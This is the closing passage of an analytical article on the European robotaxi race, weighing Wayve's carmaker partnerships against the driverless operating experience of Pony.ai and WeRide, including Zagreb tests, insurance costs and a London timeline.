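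Carmaker partners would help most at the next stage. A company that wants 20,000 robotaxis needs a factory, plus spare parts and workshops in every country where it operates. Stellantis, Nissan and Mercedes-Benz already have these. Wayve may also need less preparation in each city. WeRide began mapping Madrid only after it got its licence, whereas Wayve could start supervised tests there without an HD map.

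European governments might also prefer a European supplier. The United States has banned Chinese self-driving software in new cars from the 2027 model year. A similar rule in the EU or Britain would remove Pony.ai, WeRide, Baidu and Momenta from the race, and leave Wayve competing mainly with American and Israeli companies. So far, however, Croatia, Spain and Britain have all let Chinese companies test on their roads.

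The case for the leaders is that a company learns things from driverless operation that it can't learn from supervised driving. A badly parked van blocking the car is a brief inconvenience when a driver is present, but without one the software has to find a way out, someone in the control room has to respond, and a technician may have to drive across the city to fetch the car. A company has to remove the driver to learn how often this happens and how many staff it needs.

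Pony.ai's work in Zagreb provides some evidence that this experience transfers. The company brought a car and software that had already worked without drivers in China, and went from its first paid rides in Zagreb to driverless tests in just over five months. It still needed a local operator and new permits. One short route is weak evidence, though, and the companies have not published how often the remote staff had to help.

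Insurers also value a record of driverless operation. Pony.ai reported that, after renewal, insuring each of its latest robotaxis cost about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025. The figure probably reflects driving in China, but insurers have a reason to price risk accurately because they lose money if they charge too little. Wayve can't yet offer European insurers such a record.

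Wayve also faces the risk that its carmaker customers won't mass-produce the cars meant to carry its software. That was part of the reason Pony.ai gave up selling driver assistance in 2024, according to 虎嗅网. WeRide is a more encouraging example for Wayve, since it had delivered more than 100,000 driver-assistance systems by September while also running driverless taxis. But this means WeRide already has both of the businesses that Wayve is trying to build.

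For the next two years or so, driverless experience will probably be a bigger advantage than carmaker partnerships. A carmaker can't put thousands of robotaxis to use until the software can drive them without a supervisor, and Wayve has not yet shown that its software can. Partnerships will matter more once several companies can do this and have to compete on the price and number of their cars.

Wayve could still close much of the gap in Europe with a short driverless trial. If it matched the time Pony.ai and Verne took in Zagreb, it would carry its first invited passengers without a driver in London in early February 2027. It will probably take longer, because there was no sign of a permit application by early December.
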